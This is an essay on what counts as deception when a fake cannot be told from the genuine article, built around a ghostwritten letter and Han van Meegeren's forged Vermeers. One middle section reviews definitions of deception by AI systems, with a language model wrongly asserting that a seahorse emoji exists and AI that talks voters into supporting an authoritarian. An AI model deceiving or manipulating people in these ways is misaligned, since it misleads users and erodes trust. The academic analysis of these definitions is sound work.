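# Deception Without a Detectable Difference: False Authorship and Value That Depends on Origin

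## What deception is, and how origin can carry value

Deception is, roughly, causing someone to believe something false. The false belief may be about how things are now, such as whether a bridge is safe, or about where something came from. People often care a great deal about origins. A buyer wants a painting by the painter whose name is on it, a reader wants a memoir by someone who lived through the events, and a teacher wants an essay by the student who hands it in. A substitute can match the genuine work in every way its audience can check and still leave them with a false belief, because the belief is about the past.

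In a simple example, Ruth, a retired teacher, receives a handwritten letter signed by Daniel, a former pupil. It recalls a geography lesson, thanks her for an atlas and passes on a recipe for plum jam. In one version, Daniel spent an evening writing it. In the other, he gave a few facts to Clara, who writes letters for a living and can copy a client's handwriting. She composed the letter and wrote it out in Daniel's handwriting, and he signed it. The two letters have the same words, ink, slant and crossings-out, and every sentence in them is true. In both versions Ruth believes that Daniel wrote the letter himself, but in the second she is wrong.

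### The object and its past

Ruth can examine the letter's wording, its paper and the pressure of the pen. A good enough copy shares all of these, but no copy shares the letter's provenance, which is the history of how it was made, by whom and when. Reproducing the sheet of paper does not make Daniel's evening part of the copy's history.

A thing has origin-dependent value when its history gives it worth that an exact duplicate with a different history would lack. The jam recipe has no such value, because the jam sets equally well whoever wrote the recipe down. But if Ruth keeps the letter because Daniel gave up an evening for her, what she treasures depends entirely on its origin. So Clara's version may be "worth less" in one part of the page and not in another.

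Origin can also matter as evidence. Ruth may read the letter as a sign that Daniel remembers her fondly. The letter is then a signal, something observable that people take as evidence of a hidden quality. She might have learned the same thing from a long phone call. If his sister had already told her of his fondness, the letter would matter less as evidence, but the evening he spent on it would matter just as much.

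Clara's letter is a perfect fake because its audience cannot tell it from the genuine one and its sender misrepresents its origin. Whether a fake is perfect depends on the audience. A forensic laboratory might be able to tell the two letters apart, and someone with Clara's account book certainly could, but Ruth has access to neither. False authorship is presenting a work, openly or by implication, as made by someone who did not make it.

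### Why no detectable difference is needed

The basic argument runs in four steps.

1. Deceiving someone involves producing, or keeping alive, a false belief in that person.
2. Beliefs can be about a thing's history, and such a belief is true or false according to what happened, whether or not the thing shows any trace of it.
3. Two things can match in everything their audience can examine and still differ in history.
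4. So someone who presents both things in the same way can leave the audience with a true belief about one and a false belief about the other. Presenting one can then deceive where presenting the other does not, although no test open to the audience separates them.

In the first step, a false belief is only a necessary condition for deception. It may not be enough, and philosophers disagree about what else deception requires, so the conclusion is only that the two presentations *can* differ.

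A critic who wants to resist the argument has to deny the second step and hold that "Daniel wrote this" has no truth beyond what an examination of the sheet could reveal. That is hard to accept, because Daniel and Clara both know who wrote it, and even if both of them died and every record burned, it would still be true that Daniel either did or did not spend that evening writing. A milder critic might say that Ruth has no belief about who wrote the letter, only about its contents. That may be true of some recipients, and is surely true of most people who get a parking notice, but it is a claim about a particular audience and doesn't refute the argument. A third objection, that an undetectable difference does not *matter*, is about value. It doesn't rule out deception, since Daniel could deceive Ruth about something she has no good reason to care about.

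### Lies

In ordinary speech, "lie" covers almost any deception, but philosophers use it more narrowly. Under the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true (James Mahon, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008).

A lie requires a statement, made in conventional signs such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. A wig or a faked limp is not a statement. The speaker must believe the statement is false, but it need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards when he tries to misdirect them by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, even though the comrade turns out to be there. The speaker must also address the statement to someone. Two criminals who stage a telephone call to mislead the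 agents tapping the line may deceive those agents, but they do not lie to them. Finally, the speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement itself. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home", expecting the visitor to understand that the call is inconvenient, is not lying.

Most of the controversy concerns this requirement of intent. In one example, a student who cheated tells the dean that he did not. He knows that the dean is sure of his guilt but punishes only students who confess. He does not intend the dean to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. Some defenders of the standard definition argue that he does intend to deceive. Another possible reply is that he asserts nothing, because nobody can vouch for a statement that both parties know to be false. Neither reply has settled the dispute, and several philosophers now hold that lying does not require an intention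 to deceive.

By nearly every definition in that dispute, Daniel's letter is not a lie. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that all reasonable definitions of lying require an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes is false or at least does not believe is true. The letter contains none. A minority of philosophers would also count a true statement that deliberately implies a false one, and by their definition Daniel might have lied. Had the letter included "I am writing this at my kitchen table", Daniel would have made a statement that he knew was false and meant Ruth to believe, in a setting that assured her it was true. Carson counts any statement with those features as a lie.

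### False impressions without false sentences

People can deceive without stating anything, for example by wearing a wedding ring when they are single or a police uniform when they are civilians. They can also deceive with true statements, as when a historian with a doctorate books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping to pass for a rich physician. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to create a false belief.

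People almost always communicate authorship in this unspoken way. Letters seldom contain the sentence "I composed this". Instead, a signature, a byline or the setting in which a work appears indicates who made it. An implied authorship claim is what an audience is entitled to conclude from such cues about who made a work, without anyone saying so.

It matters whether the recipient is entitled to the inference. Ruth might also conclude that Daniel used the fountain pen she once gave him, and if he did not, she has simply guessed wrong. But when a personal letter is in the signer's own handwriting, the recipient has good reason to think the signer wrote it, and the signer knows this. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 analysis of assertion includes a similar condition. On their view, a speaker asserts something only when the speaker believes the conditions justify the hearer in thinking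 that the speaker accepts it and means to influence the hearer's belief. This test can also be applied to signatures. A person who signs a contract does not thereby claim to have written it, since everyone knows that lawyers draft contracts.

Silence is harder to classify. Suppose Ruth tells Daniel's sister how touched she is that he took the time to write, and the sister, who knows about Clara, says nothing. Chisholm and Feehan would count this as deception by omission, along with leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected. Definitions that require the deceiver to cause the belief, or cause it to persist, do not fit this case well, because Ruth would have kept her belief anyway. Silence can even amount to a statement where a procedure gives it a fixed meaning. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California case, a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand counted as a negative answer,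 and he was convicted of perjury.

### Deception as intention

Mahon formulates the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive, though it is still a lie.

Mahon's own version also counts keeping a false belief going as deception, and it requires the deceiver to bring about *evidence* on which the victim bases the belief. This requirement excludes a surgeon who makes Ben believe there are vampires in England by operating on his brain, but not someone who convinces him with a book purporting to prove it. Clara's letter fits the amended definition because Daniel arranged for the sheet that serves as evidence.

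In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2020) raises the more fundamental objection that deception cannot be defined as intentionally causing false beliefs, because some manipulation does that without deceiving anyone. An intentionalist can reply that the evidence clause already excludes cases in which the false belief bypasses the victim's judgment. It is less clear whether the clause excludes all the cases Cohen has in mind.

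Requiring the deceiver to believe that the victim's belief is false creates a smaller problem, which matters especially for perfect fakes. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in a garden where a shy live one lives, so that Evelyn will believe she is looking at a rabbit whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake. Alyce seems to have deceived her, but Alyce did not know which one Evelyn saw, and so did not believe that Evelyn's belief was false. Daniel could do the same with the two letters, since he cannot tell them apart either, by shuffling them and posting the one on top. Carson's remedy in earlier work was to require only that the belief is false and that the deceiver does not believe it is true. With that change, the intent-based account covers the shuffled letters.

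### Deception as function

A more serious challenge comes from people who systematically mislead others without meaning to. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) discusses the women of Renaissance Venice who used extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils. Pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them. On Krstić's reading, wide pupils made the women more attractive because they gave a false impression of arousal. Nobody knew this at the time. The women thought large pupils were beautiful in themselves, so they cannot have intended the false impression. Krstić holds that they still deceived their admirers.

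The model case of deception is a firefly. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males it attracts. The copied flash persists because it misleads the males and so brings the females food, and intention plays no part in this explanation.

Krstić states the account for a behaviour or trait M, a result F and a context C. There is deception when:

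- F is the result of M in C;
- M produces F by misleading;
- the function of M in C is to mislead; and
- M, partly because it has that function, contributes causally to misleading.

Something is deception because it has the function and misleads accordingly. The clauses about F explain why the behaviour exists. A thing's "function" here is the nearest effect for which natural selection, or some comparable process, recently favoured it. The heart's function, for example, is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is the result. Krstić follows *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017), which gave a simpler definition. It calls a state of affairs deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state and does lead to one. *Deception as Mimicry* treats deception as a kind of mimicry, which suits perfect fakes well, since they succeed by resembling something that their audience already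 trusts.

A newly invented fraud is an obvious counterexample, because it is plainly deception but has no history of selection. Krstić answers that when someone acts in order to deceive, the intention supplies the function. This handles the case, but functions now have two quite different sources, and a critic may wonder how much the account still unifies.

Krstić also faces a charge of circularity, since the Venetian women support the theory and the theory classifies them as deceivers. The reply is that rival theories of animal deception, which rely on the sender's benefit or on the exploitation of the receiver's habits, classify them the same way. This will persuade people who already think human deception works like a firefly's. An intentionalist can reserve "deceive" for intended cases and say the women merely misled their admirers. This disagreement is partly about word choice. The functional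 account still identifies a real phenomenon, false impressions that recur because they bring some benefit, and it would be odd to group those with slips of the tongue.

Both camps agree that misleading someone by mistake or by accident is not deceiving them. Krstić uses J. L. Austin's donkey example to distinguish the two. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he took it for his own has shot it by mistake. If he aims at his own donkey, but it moves as he fires and the bullet hits his neighbour's, he has shot his neighbour's donkey by accident.

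### Deception as effect

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception without reference to intention or function, because people need protection from misleading output while it remains controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions. The standard is meant for AI systems and is deliberately stricter than the one people apply to each other.

On this definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to some question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". In those conditions, she has all the available information relevant to the question and enough time to think, given how hard the question is. Information is available if humanity as a whole can access it, for instance on the public internet. The conditions are *semi*-ideal because she need not reason well or draw the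 right conclusions. Tarsney wants conditions that an experimenter could approximate with real people, so that no developer or regulator has to decide what is true.

For a yes-or-no question, distance is the gap between the probability Ruth gives a proposition, p, and the probability she would give it under semi-ideal conditions, q. If q is higher than p, a statement misleads her when it lowers her probability, or raises it so far past q that she ends up further from q than she began. For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

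The leading objection to Tarsney's definition is that it counts honest mistakes as deception. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 work in progress, Thormann gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. It is Monday, but she believes it is Tuesday and tells John to hurry or they will miss the Tuesday seminar. John doesn't believe her until she shows him the phone. Mary is honestly mistaken, but her statement meets Tarsney's definition because John would have known the date under semi-ideal conditions.

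Thormann makes the same objection to Dung (2025). *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* sets the minimum for deception as the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. Convincing John served Mary's goal of not looking foolish. In the machine version, a language model's training data includes forum posts claiming that there is a seahorse emoji. The model represents this as true, tells a user so and links to a post as proof.

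To fix this, Thormann brings back something like belief and desire in a thinner form, as internal states that jointly steer behaviour. In this account, a system deceives strategically when it causes a false belief, represents that belief as false, has a desire-like state aimed at the hearer believing it, and represents its own behaviour as a way to bring this about. A thermostat has very simple states of this kind about temperature but none about what anyone else believes, so it cannot deceive. Thormann concedes that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define deception in full.

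The defence of an effect-based standard is that the harm is the same with or without intent. A system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous, in Tarsney's words, "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg, argues similarly in the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*. Simon admits that dropping intent makes deception harder to distinguish from mistake, but defends the choice by analogy with discrimination law, where a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal impact even if nobody can prove a motive. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, rejects an intent requirement because an auditor cannot determine intent from a transcript. It also faults a claim about provenance that goes beyond what its basis supports, even if nothing contradicts the claim.

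These are good reasons to write rules that way, but weaker reasons to think that Mary and a con artist have done the same thing. Ruth would want to know whether Daniel is more like Mary or the con artist.

### The two letters under each account

Daniel's own letter, sent in the ordinary way, is neither a lie nor a deception on the intent-based and functional accounts. Three versions of the story show where the accounts differ on Clara's letter.

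| | Daniel hires Clara so that Ruth will think he wrote the letter | Daniel uses a letter service because its letters get warm replies, and never considers what Ruth will believe | Daniel writes his own letter but posts Clara's by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard definition of a lie | No lie | No lie | No lie |
| Intent-based account | Deception | No deception | No deception |
| Functional account | Deception | Deception, if such letters persist because recipients take them for the sender's own | Unclear |
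| Effect-based account | Depends on public records | Depends on public records | Depends on public records |

With the letter service, Daniel is in the same position as the Venetian women. He knows that the letters work but has not asked why. If they work because people like Ruth credit the sender with the writing, then their function is to mislead, even though he is innocent. An intentionalist could say that he must at least have foreseen what Ruth would think, and that foreseeing and accepting an effect is close to intending it. That is plausible for most people in Daniel's position, but it fails for someone who never thought about what the recipient would believe.

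As in Austin's donkey case, Daniel mistook one thing for another that looked like it. His act has no misleading function, because he thought he was posting his own letter, but the sheet does have one, because Clara made it to pass for his. Krstić's short formula is that deception occurs when the function of the thing that misleads is to mislead, so whether this is deception depends on whether the act or the sheet misleads Ruth. The sheet seems the better candidate, since it is what she reads. If so, a perfect fake can deceive when nobody is deceiving anyone, which many readers will find hard to accept.

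The effect-based verdict depends on whether any record shows that Daniel ordered the letter, which the other accounts ignore. Suppose that before opening the envelope Ruth would have put the chance that Daniel wrote the letter himself at 0.5, and that reading it takes her to 0.95. If Clara's firm publishes a client list with Daniel's order on it, a Ruth who had seen the list might say 0.05. The letter has then doubled her distance from that figure, from 0.45 to 0.9, and counts as deceptive. If no such record exists, a fully briefed Ruth would know nothing more than she does now, and might well settle on 0.95 herself. The letter has then moved her to the figure she would endorse, so it is not deceptive. On this account, Daniel makes the letter less deceptive by hiding its history better.

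Tarsney's definition also has the odd result that an honest letter can count as deceptive. If the firm lists Daniel as a client by mistake, the letter he wrote himself moves Ruth away from what the public evidence would lead her to think. Both results follow from measuring belief against available information instead of against the truth. In effect, the definition replaces the first step of the basic argument, which concerns false belief, so an undetectable difference in origin counts only if some public record of it exists outside the object.

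One repair would be to let "available" include what the sender could have told the recipient, which would ordinarily restore the verdict that Daniel deceived Ruth. But this would give up some of what Tarsney wanted, since an experimenter can give people public records but not a secret that only Daniel and Clara share. Tarsney's practical proposals would instead require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt and the full unedited output. Where such a rule applied, a text's history would be part of the available information, so a false impression about its authorship would count as deceptive under the existing definition.

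## Van Meegeren's Vermeers: does a difference nobody can see matter?

Old paintings usually come with a record of who has owned them, and buyers rely on it, along with expert opinion, to judge who painted them. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren (1889–1947) invented such a record for *The Supper at Emmaus*, which he had painted himself. The picture then hung in a Rotterdam museum as the work of Johannes Vermeer, the seventeenth-century painter from Delft, and art historians compared it in importance with Rembrandt's *Night Watch*. Philosophers have argued about it for some sixty years because Van Meegeren's confession did not change the paint on the canvas.

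### Painting and selling *The Supper at Emmaus*

Only thirty-odd paintings by Vermeer survive, most of them quiet interiors. One has a biblical subject and another a mythological one, and specialists suspected that there had been others. Richardson (1950) writes in *The Van Meegeren affair* that Vermeer scholars of the 1930s believed in a lost series made for the meeting place of a secret religious society, and also believed that Vermeer had gone to Italy and learned from Caravaggio. Van Meegeren painted what they were looking for, the risen Christ at table with two disciples, and based the composition on Caravaggio. Keazor (2013) points out in *Mieux que l'original* that experts who had hoped for such a find for so long were less likely to doubt it. The subject also made the picture harder to compare directly with the famous interiors.

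The paint was the most difficult part to fake, because oil paint takes about fifty years to harden fully. According to the reference site Essential Vermeer, Van Meegeren spent four years on the problem and solved it by mixing his pigments with Bakelite, a synthetic resin, and baking the canvas. He painted on a genuine seventeenth-century canvas, from which he had scraped most of the old picture while keeping its network of cracks. Afterwards he rolled the canvas round a cylinder to open more cracks and filled them with ink to imitate dirt.

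The painting came with a false history involving a castle in Holland and a Dutch family that had moved to the south of France with its pictures. A lawyer posing as the trustee of a family estate showed it to Abraham Bredius, aged 83, whom colleagues called "the Pope" because his opinion carried such weight. Bredius certified it and announced it in the *Burlington Magazine* in 1937 as "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam bought it for 520,000 guilders before the Rijksmuseum could, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*. Bredius contributed some of the money.

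More biblical "Vermeers" followed during the German occupation. They were worse paintings, and most cost more. The Dutch state paid about 1.3 million guilders for *The Washing of the Feet*. Willy Auping, a curator at another Dutch museum, wrote in his diary that it was absurd to believe Vermeer could have painted anything so bad, but the diary became known only decades later. According to The New York Review of Books, all these attributions depended on the *Emmaus*. The *Emmaus* itself had gone into wartime storage after a couple of years on show.

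One of the buyers was Hermann Göring. In May 1945 Dutch investigators traced the sale to Van Meegeren and arrested him for collaboration. After two weeks in prison, or six according to Richardson, he said he had painted Göring's Vermeer himself, along with the *Emmaus*, several other Vermeers and two fake Pieter de Hoochs. Nobody believed him. He then painted another, *Jesus among the Doctors*, under guard, and laboratory tests found the modern resin in the others. In 1947 an Amsterdam court sentenced him to a year in prison for forgery, and he died of a heart attack that December. He had told reporters that he wanted revenge on critics who despised his own work. His biographer Jonathan Lopez, in the extract printed in Harvard Magazine's *A Liar's Biography*, calls this story "extravagantly untrue", because Van Meegeren had worked for decades with a ring of dealers in fake old masters.

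Richardson, writing less than five years after the confession, still thought the *Emmaus* a masterpiece "as fakes go", but called the later fakes "blatant horrors" whose heavy-lidded faces could not be older than 1860. A writer in the New York Review of Books cannot see how anyone took even the *Emmaus* for a Vermeer, and notes that the biblical fakes look exactly like the religious pictures Van Meegeren had painted under his own name in the 1920s. The *Emmaus* has since acquired a value of its own. Staff answering questions on Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's page about the picture, *The men at Emmaus*, describe it as one of the public's favourites because of its story.

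### New pictures in another man's name

Van Meegeren composed new pictures, rather than copying existing Vermeers, and passed them off as Vermeer's. Negrich (2011), in *Philosophy of Art Forgeries*, suggests that this is why philosophers discuss him so much. Carrara and Soavi (2010), in *Copies, Replicas, and Counterfeits of Artworks and Artefacts*, use the case to argue against the dictionary definition of a counterfeit as a copy presented as the original. They also retell an extreme example from the philosopher Michael Wreen. In a world that has sculptors but no painters, an artist named Ginus announces that he will invent painting and shuts himself in his studio. Kidnappers take him, and a man named Linus paints the world's first picture and attributes it to Ginus. The picture is a forgery even though no genuine painting exists for it to imitate.

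A buyer who suspects a copy can look for the original, but the *Emmaus* had no original, so anyone who doubted it could only compare it with Vermeer's work in general. People who admired it were admiring Van Meegeren's design, whereas someone who admires a faithful copy of a Vermeer is largely admiring Vermeer's. Visitors to Rotterdam also left with a wrong idea of what Vermeer had painted.

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968), which set the terms of the modern debate, defines a forgery as an object "falsely purporting to have the history of production requisite for" the original work, or for *an* original work. This covers both kinds of forgery. A copy of a particular Vermeer purports to be the very canvas he painted, while the *Emmaus* purported only to be a painting by him. Goodman calls an art "autographic" if even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine. Painting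 is autographic, but written music is not, since an accurate copy of a Haydn score is as genuine as any other.

Carrara and Soavi object that this definition does not separate forgery from honest error. A critic who in good faith credits a Giotto fresco to Cimabue also gives it a false history. They propose that a counterfeit is something that somebody intentionally produced to convince someone else that it has a historical property it lacks. Their definition therefore requires intent, and accounts of deception disagree about whether deception requires it too. Van Meegeren's picture meets both definitions, and for Bredius in 1937 it was a perfect fake.

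### Snobbery and originality

The writer Arthur Koestler thought it snobbish to prefer an original to a good forgery. His argument, as Prospect's *Keeping it real* (2010) reports it, comes to something like this:

1. A picture's aesthetic qualities depend on how it looks.
2. How it looks does not depend on who painted it.
3. So learning who painted it gives nobody an aesthetic reason to think better or worse of it.
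4. People who do think worse of it are responding to something else, such as rarity or a famous name, and are mistaking that for a judgement of the picture.

Art is not like stamp collecting, where rarity can make an item more valuable. The Art and Culture Zone's *Are We Snobs for Not Admiring a Forgery* (2017) describes one of Koestler's examples, a set of Gothic wall paintings in Lübeck. Lothar Malskat, hired to help restore them in 1948, added paintings of his own.

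Some of what critics wrote about Van Meegeren supports Koestler. Richardson concedes that the drawing, colour and brushwork in the fakes may at times be identical to Vermeer's, but says the fakes lack "the prestige of a great mind" and the glory that a painter's whole output casts on each work. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton holds that forgeries misrepresent what an artist has achieved, but he also explains why cases like this embarrass critics. If a painting looks the same after it is exposed as a fake, critics who then withdraw their praise seem never to have been praising the painting for itself.

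But the charge of snobbery fits the people who praised the *Emmaus* in 1937 better than those who dismiss it now. Bredius considered it a masterpiece, while most people who write about it today find it hideous. On Koestler's premises, at least one of these judgements must be wrong. If Vermeer's name inflated the earlier judgement, the later one is a correction, and removing the name helped people see the picture for what it was.

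In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), Alfred Lessing agrees with Koestler about aesthetics, and also uses the word "snobbery", but thinks that a forgery does have a fault. Irvin explains his reasoning in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (2007). Aesthetic merit depends on how a work looks, which being a forgery does not affect. Originality, in the sense Lessing cares about, is what the whole output of an artist or a school contributed to art when it was new. Vermeer's way of painting was such a contribution in the seventeenth century but no longer in the twentieth, so the *Emmaus* lacks originality, which is an artistic failing rather than an aesthetic one. Lessing needs this historical sense of the word because nobody had painted that picture before, so the *Emmaus* was original in the everyday sense.

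Lessing adds that a forgery lacks integrity because its style does not belong to its date. Irvin objects that a forgery's style can suit its date, as it would have if Georges Braque had signed his own Cubist pictures with Picasso's name. Irvin also notes that the contemporary artists Komar and Melamid openly work in the styles of the past without forging anything. Lack of originality cannot fully explain what is wrong with a forgery either, because most honest paintings add nothing to the history of art, and nobody puts them in the same class as Van Meegeren's.

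### Learning to see the difference

Goodman disputes Koestler's second premise. Imagine a viewer in front of two pictures, an original on the left and a forged copy on the right, who can see no difference between them but has learned from a laboratory which is which. Goodman holds that there is already an aesthetic difference between them for this viewer:

1. Failing to see a difference today does not prove that the viewer will never see one.
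2. Knowing that one picture is forged is evidence that there may be a visible difference to find.
3. This knowledge changes how the viewer ought to look now, by guiding what to examine and compare, and it turns the looking into training.
4. Something that changes how a person ought to look at two pictures makes an aesthetic difference between them for that person.

It does not follow that the forgery is the worse picture, and Goodman expressly denies arguing for that.

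Goodman uses Van Meegeren's pictures as an illustration, and Hopkins explains how it works in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*. While the fakes passed as Vermeers, anybody judging a new one compared it with a group that already contained Van Meegerens. Once people knew the truth, they could compare the Vermeers with the Van Meegerens and begin to tell apart features they had attributed to a single painter. This is at least part of why amateurs now see at a glance differences that the best experts missed.

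Auping's diary counts against the idea that people simply see what the label tells them to, both before and after the exposure, because he found *The Washing of the Feet* crude while it was still labelled a Vermeer. It also shows that a sharp enough eye could do without the knowledge that Goodman's viewer relies on. Dirk Hannema, the museum director who bought the *Emmaus*, went on defending the pictures as Vermeers for years after the confession. This doesn't contradict Goodman, because Hannema never accepted that they were forgeries and so had no reason to look at them differently.

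The fourth step is the weak point. *Art, Authenticity in*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically *relevant* one. If a waiter says that one of two glasses of wine may come from a corked bottle, you have good reason to taste both again, but that doesn't mean they taste different.

### A fake that stays undetectable for ever

Goodman's argument depends on a difference that someone might find later. In Van Meegeren's case there were several, including the resin, pigments that nobody used before the nineteenth century, and the faces. But suppose an original and its double will look the same to everyone for ever. Hopkins calls the sceptical view of such a pair "Manifestationism" and derives it from two principles, which appear here as the first two premises:

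1. A feature of a work matters aesthetically only if it figures in the experience of the work.
2. A feature figures in someone's experience only if that person can tell cases that have it from cases that lack it.
3. Nobody can tell perfect doubles apart by looking.
4. So perfect doubles do not differ in any feature that matters aesthetically.

This is a more careful version of Koestler's position. It rules out authorship, and also ground-breaking originality, which most people count among the things they admire in art.

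Goodman replies that nobody could prove just by looking that no one will ever see a difference. If the proof has to come from elsewhere, then whether the pictures differ aesthetically depends on something other than looking, which the sceptic wanted to deny. Hopkins shows that the sceptic can escape this by revising the link between experience and telling pictures apart, so that a feature counts if the viewer can detect it or could learn to. The sceptic can then agree with Goodman about every fake that someone might one day detect, and still hold that perfect doubles do not differ aesthetically. This position is consistent, and Goodman's argument about training does not rule it out, so the argument gives no reason to care about the origin of a fake that nobody could ever detect.

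Hopkins would rather give up altogether the assumption that if we experience two things differently, we can tell them apart. Hopkins borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which a society has no paintings but does have "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* whose surfaces stand out from the wall to varying degrees. Picasso's flat canvas, which seems violent to us, might strike these people as cold and lifeless. If one object can look different depending on what the viewer compares it with, then so can two identical objects, even to a viewer who can't tell them apart.

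That is not enough, because experiences can change for silly reasons. A comedian can make an audience hear absurd English sentences in an Italian aria without teaching them anything about the aria. Hopkins's solution is to count only the experience that fits how the work really is. A viewer could see either double as ground-breaking, but would be right about only one. Ground-breaking originality can therefore matter aesthetically even when only one of two perfect doubles has it.

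A sceptic will answer that the double provides the same experience, so there is no reason to go and look at the original. Hopkins replies that an experience's accuracy might itself be a reason to prefer it, and compares the question to Robert Nozick's about whether to choose real life over life in an "experience machine". Hopkins also admits not having shown that people can *see* a painting as original or as a Vermeer, as opposed to knowing or believing it while they look. Bredius's rapture in front of the *Emmaus* suggests that they can, although a sceptic could put it down to belief and excitement.

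Rowe (2013) holds in *The Problem of Perfect Fakes* that a work of art is identified partly by the history of its production, so two paintings can match molecule for molecule and still be different works. Rowe thinks Goodman would have to call such a pair a single work, but that is hard to reconcile with Goodman's view that even the most exact duplicate of a painting is not genuine.

Two different works could still be equally good, so Rowe also needs cases in which history affects merit. One is Jane Austen's *Northanger Abbey*, which she probably wrote in 1798 or 1799 and which makes fun of the Gothic novels then in fashion. The first publisher to buy it never printed it, and by 1816 Austen feared that the satire had become dated. In 2007 David Lassman sent publishers the opening of the novel with the names changed. Rowe presumes that Austen would have been even more pessimistic about the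 novel's artistic prospects if the same words had first appeared that year. A reader who thinks the book is new does seem to be reading a weaker satire, even though every sentence is as good as before.

Arthur Danto's examples involve no copying. *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) begins with an imaginary exhibition of identical red canvases. One depicts the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it and the Egyptians have drowned. Two are titled *Red Square*, one a Moscow cityscape and the other a geometric abstraction. Another is a canvas that the Renaissance painter Giorgione primed in red but never painted on, and another is merely an object with red paint on it, not a work of art. Danto concludes that appearance does not determine what a work is about, or even whether something is a work. As Prospect summarises the view, an object's history is part of what it is, even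 if that history is hidden.

A Manifestationist can accept all of this and reply that what a picture is about is separate from its aesthetic merit. Irvin thinks this separation is hard to maintain, since a painting's value, like a novel's, can lie partly in the ideas it expresses. Part of this disagreement is about how broadly to use the word "aesthetic". Danto's canvases show that a history nobody can see can make two objects different works, but nobody in his exhibition has forged anything. It takes a further argument to show that the *Emmaus* is a worse picture because Van Meegeren painted it.

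### Damage to the genuine Vermeers

Irvin thinks that these philosophers, apart from Goodman, have looked for the harm in the wrong place. They ask what is wrong with the forged picture, when an undetected forgery also spoils people's understanding of genuine ones. Put as premises:

1. People have no fixed rules for judging art. They learn by placing provisional trust in experts, and in artists whose work they already have reason to admire.
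2. They come to value the features they find in admired works, and use them in judging other works.
3. An undetected forgery adds features to the admired works that do not belong there.
4. So it leads people to misjudge genuine works, including some that nobody forged.

The Vermeer attributions illustrate each step. Bredius's certificate made the *Emmaus* a trusted work. Its figures have deep-set, hollow eyes, more like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities than any in Vermeer's portraits. Viewers in the 1930s thought better of the picture because of this look, and since they didn't recognise it as their own period's taste, they took it for a trait of Vermeer's. Van Meegeren also forged Frans Hals and de Hooch, so some paintings attributed to them would have seemed to share features with Vermeer's that came from van Meegeren himself.

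After the exposure, scholars had to revise their picture of Vermeer. The art historian A. B. de Vries listed forty-three works in a 1939 book and thirty-five in the 1948 edition, and said that the forgery affair "opened my eyes completely". This supports Irvin's further claim that exposed forgeries are worth studying because they reveal habits of taste that people cannot notice in themselves.

But Van Meegeren's biblical pictures cannot account for most of the works de Vries removed, since only the *Emmaus* was known by 1939. Scholars' idea of Vermeer was already inaccurate. Six of the fifteen "Vermeers" in an exhibition Hannema organised in 1935 were not by Vermeer. Late in life, Hannema also attributed paintings in his own collection to Vermeer, apparently sincerely. If other experts had accepted these attributions, they would have gone wrong in the way Irvin describes, even though no forger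 was involved. So Irvin gives a good reason to care who painted a picture, but the harm comes from false attribution, and an honest mistake can do as much harm as a fraud.

Irvin's argument also weakens somewhat as fakes get better. A forger who removes everything foreign to the artist's style stays undetected for longer but, as Irvin allows, may do less damage in the meantime. *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl*, two fakes from the 1920s that Lopez also credits to Van Meegeren, are much more plausible imitations than the *Emmaus*. They entered the National Gallery of Art in Washington as Vermeers in 1937, and the museum reassigned them to a follower only in 1973. Viewers of a flawless imitation would learn nothing false about how Vermeer painted, but they would still be misled about what he painted and when. Irvin counts that as part of understanding art, because a work's merit depends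 partly on what came before and after it.

### What the buyers believed

These philosophers can all accept that Van Meegeren deceived his buyers. Koestler complains that people care too much about who painted a picture, but a snob can be deceived as easily as anyone else. The Boijmans museum believed it was buying a Vermeer, and Van Meegeren knew it was not. He had also faked the evidence, including the cracks in the paint and the story of the family with the castle. Daniel's letter to Ruth contained no false sentence, but the painting's pedigree was an explicit lie, and the canvas carried a false signature that Bredius singled out as "beautiful".

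The intent-based account of deception therefore clearly applies, and so does the functional one, since the pictures were made to mislead experts. Tarsney's effect-based test is harder to apply. No public record in 1937 connected the *Emmaus* with Van Meegeren, but a laboratory could have found the resin in the paint. Whether the sale counts as deceptive on that test depends on whether "available" information includes the result of an analysis that nobody had yet done.

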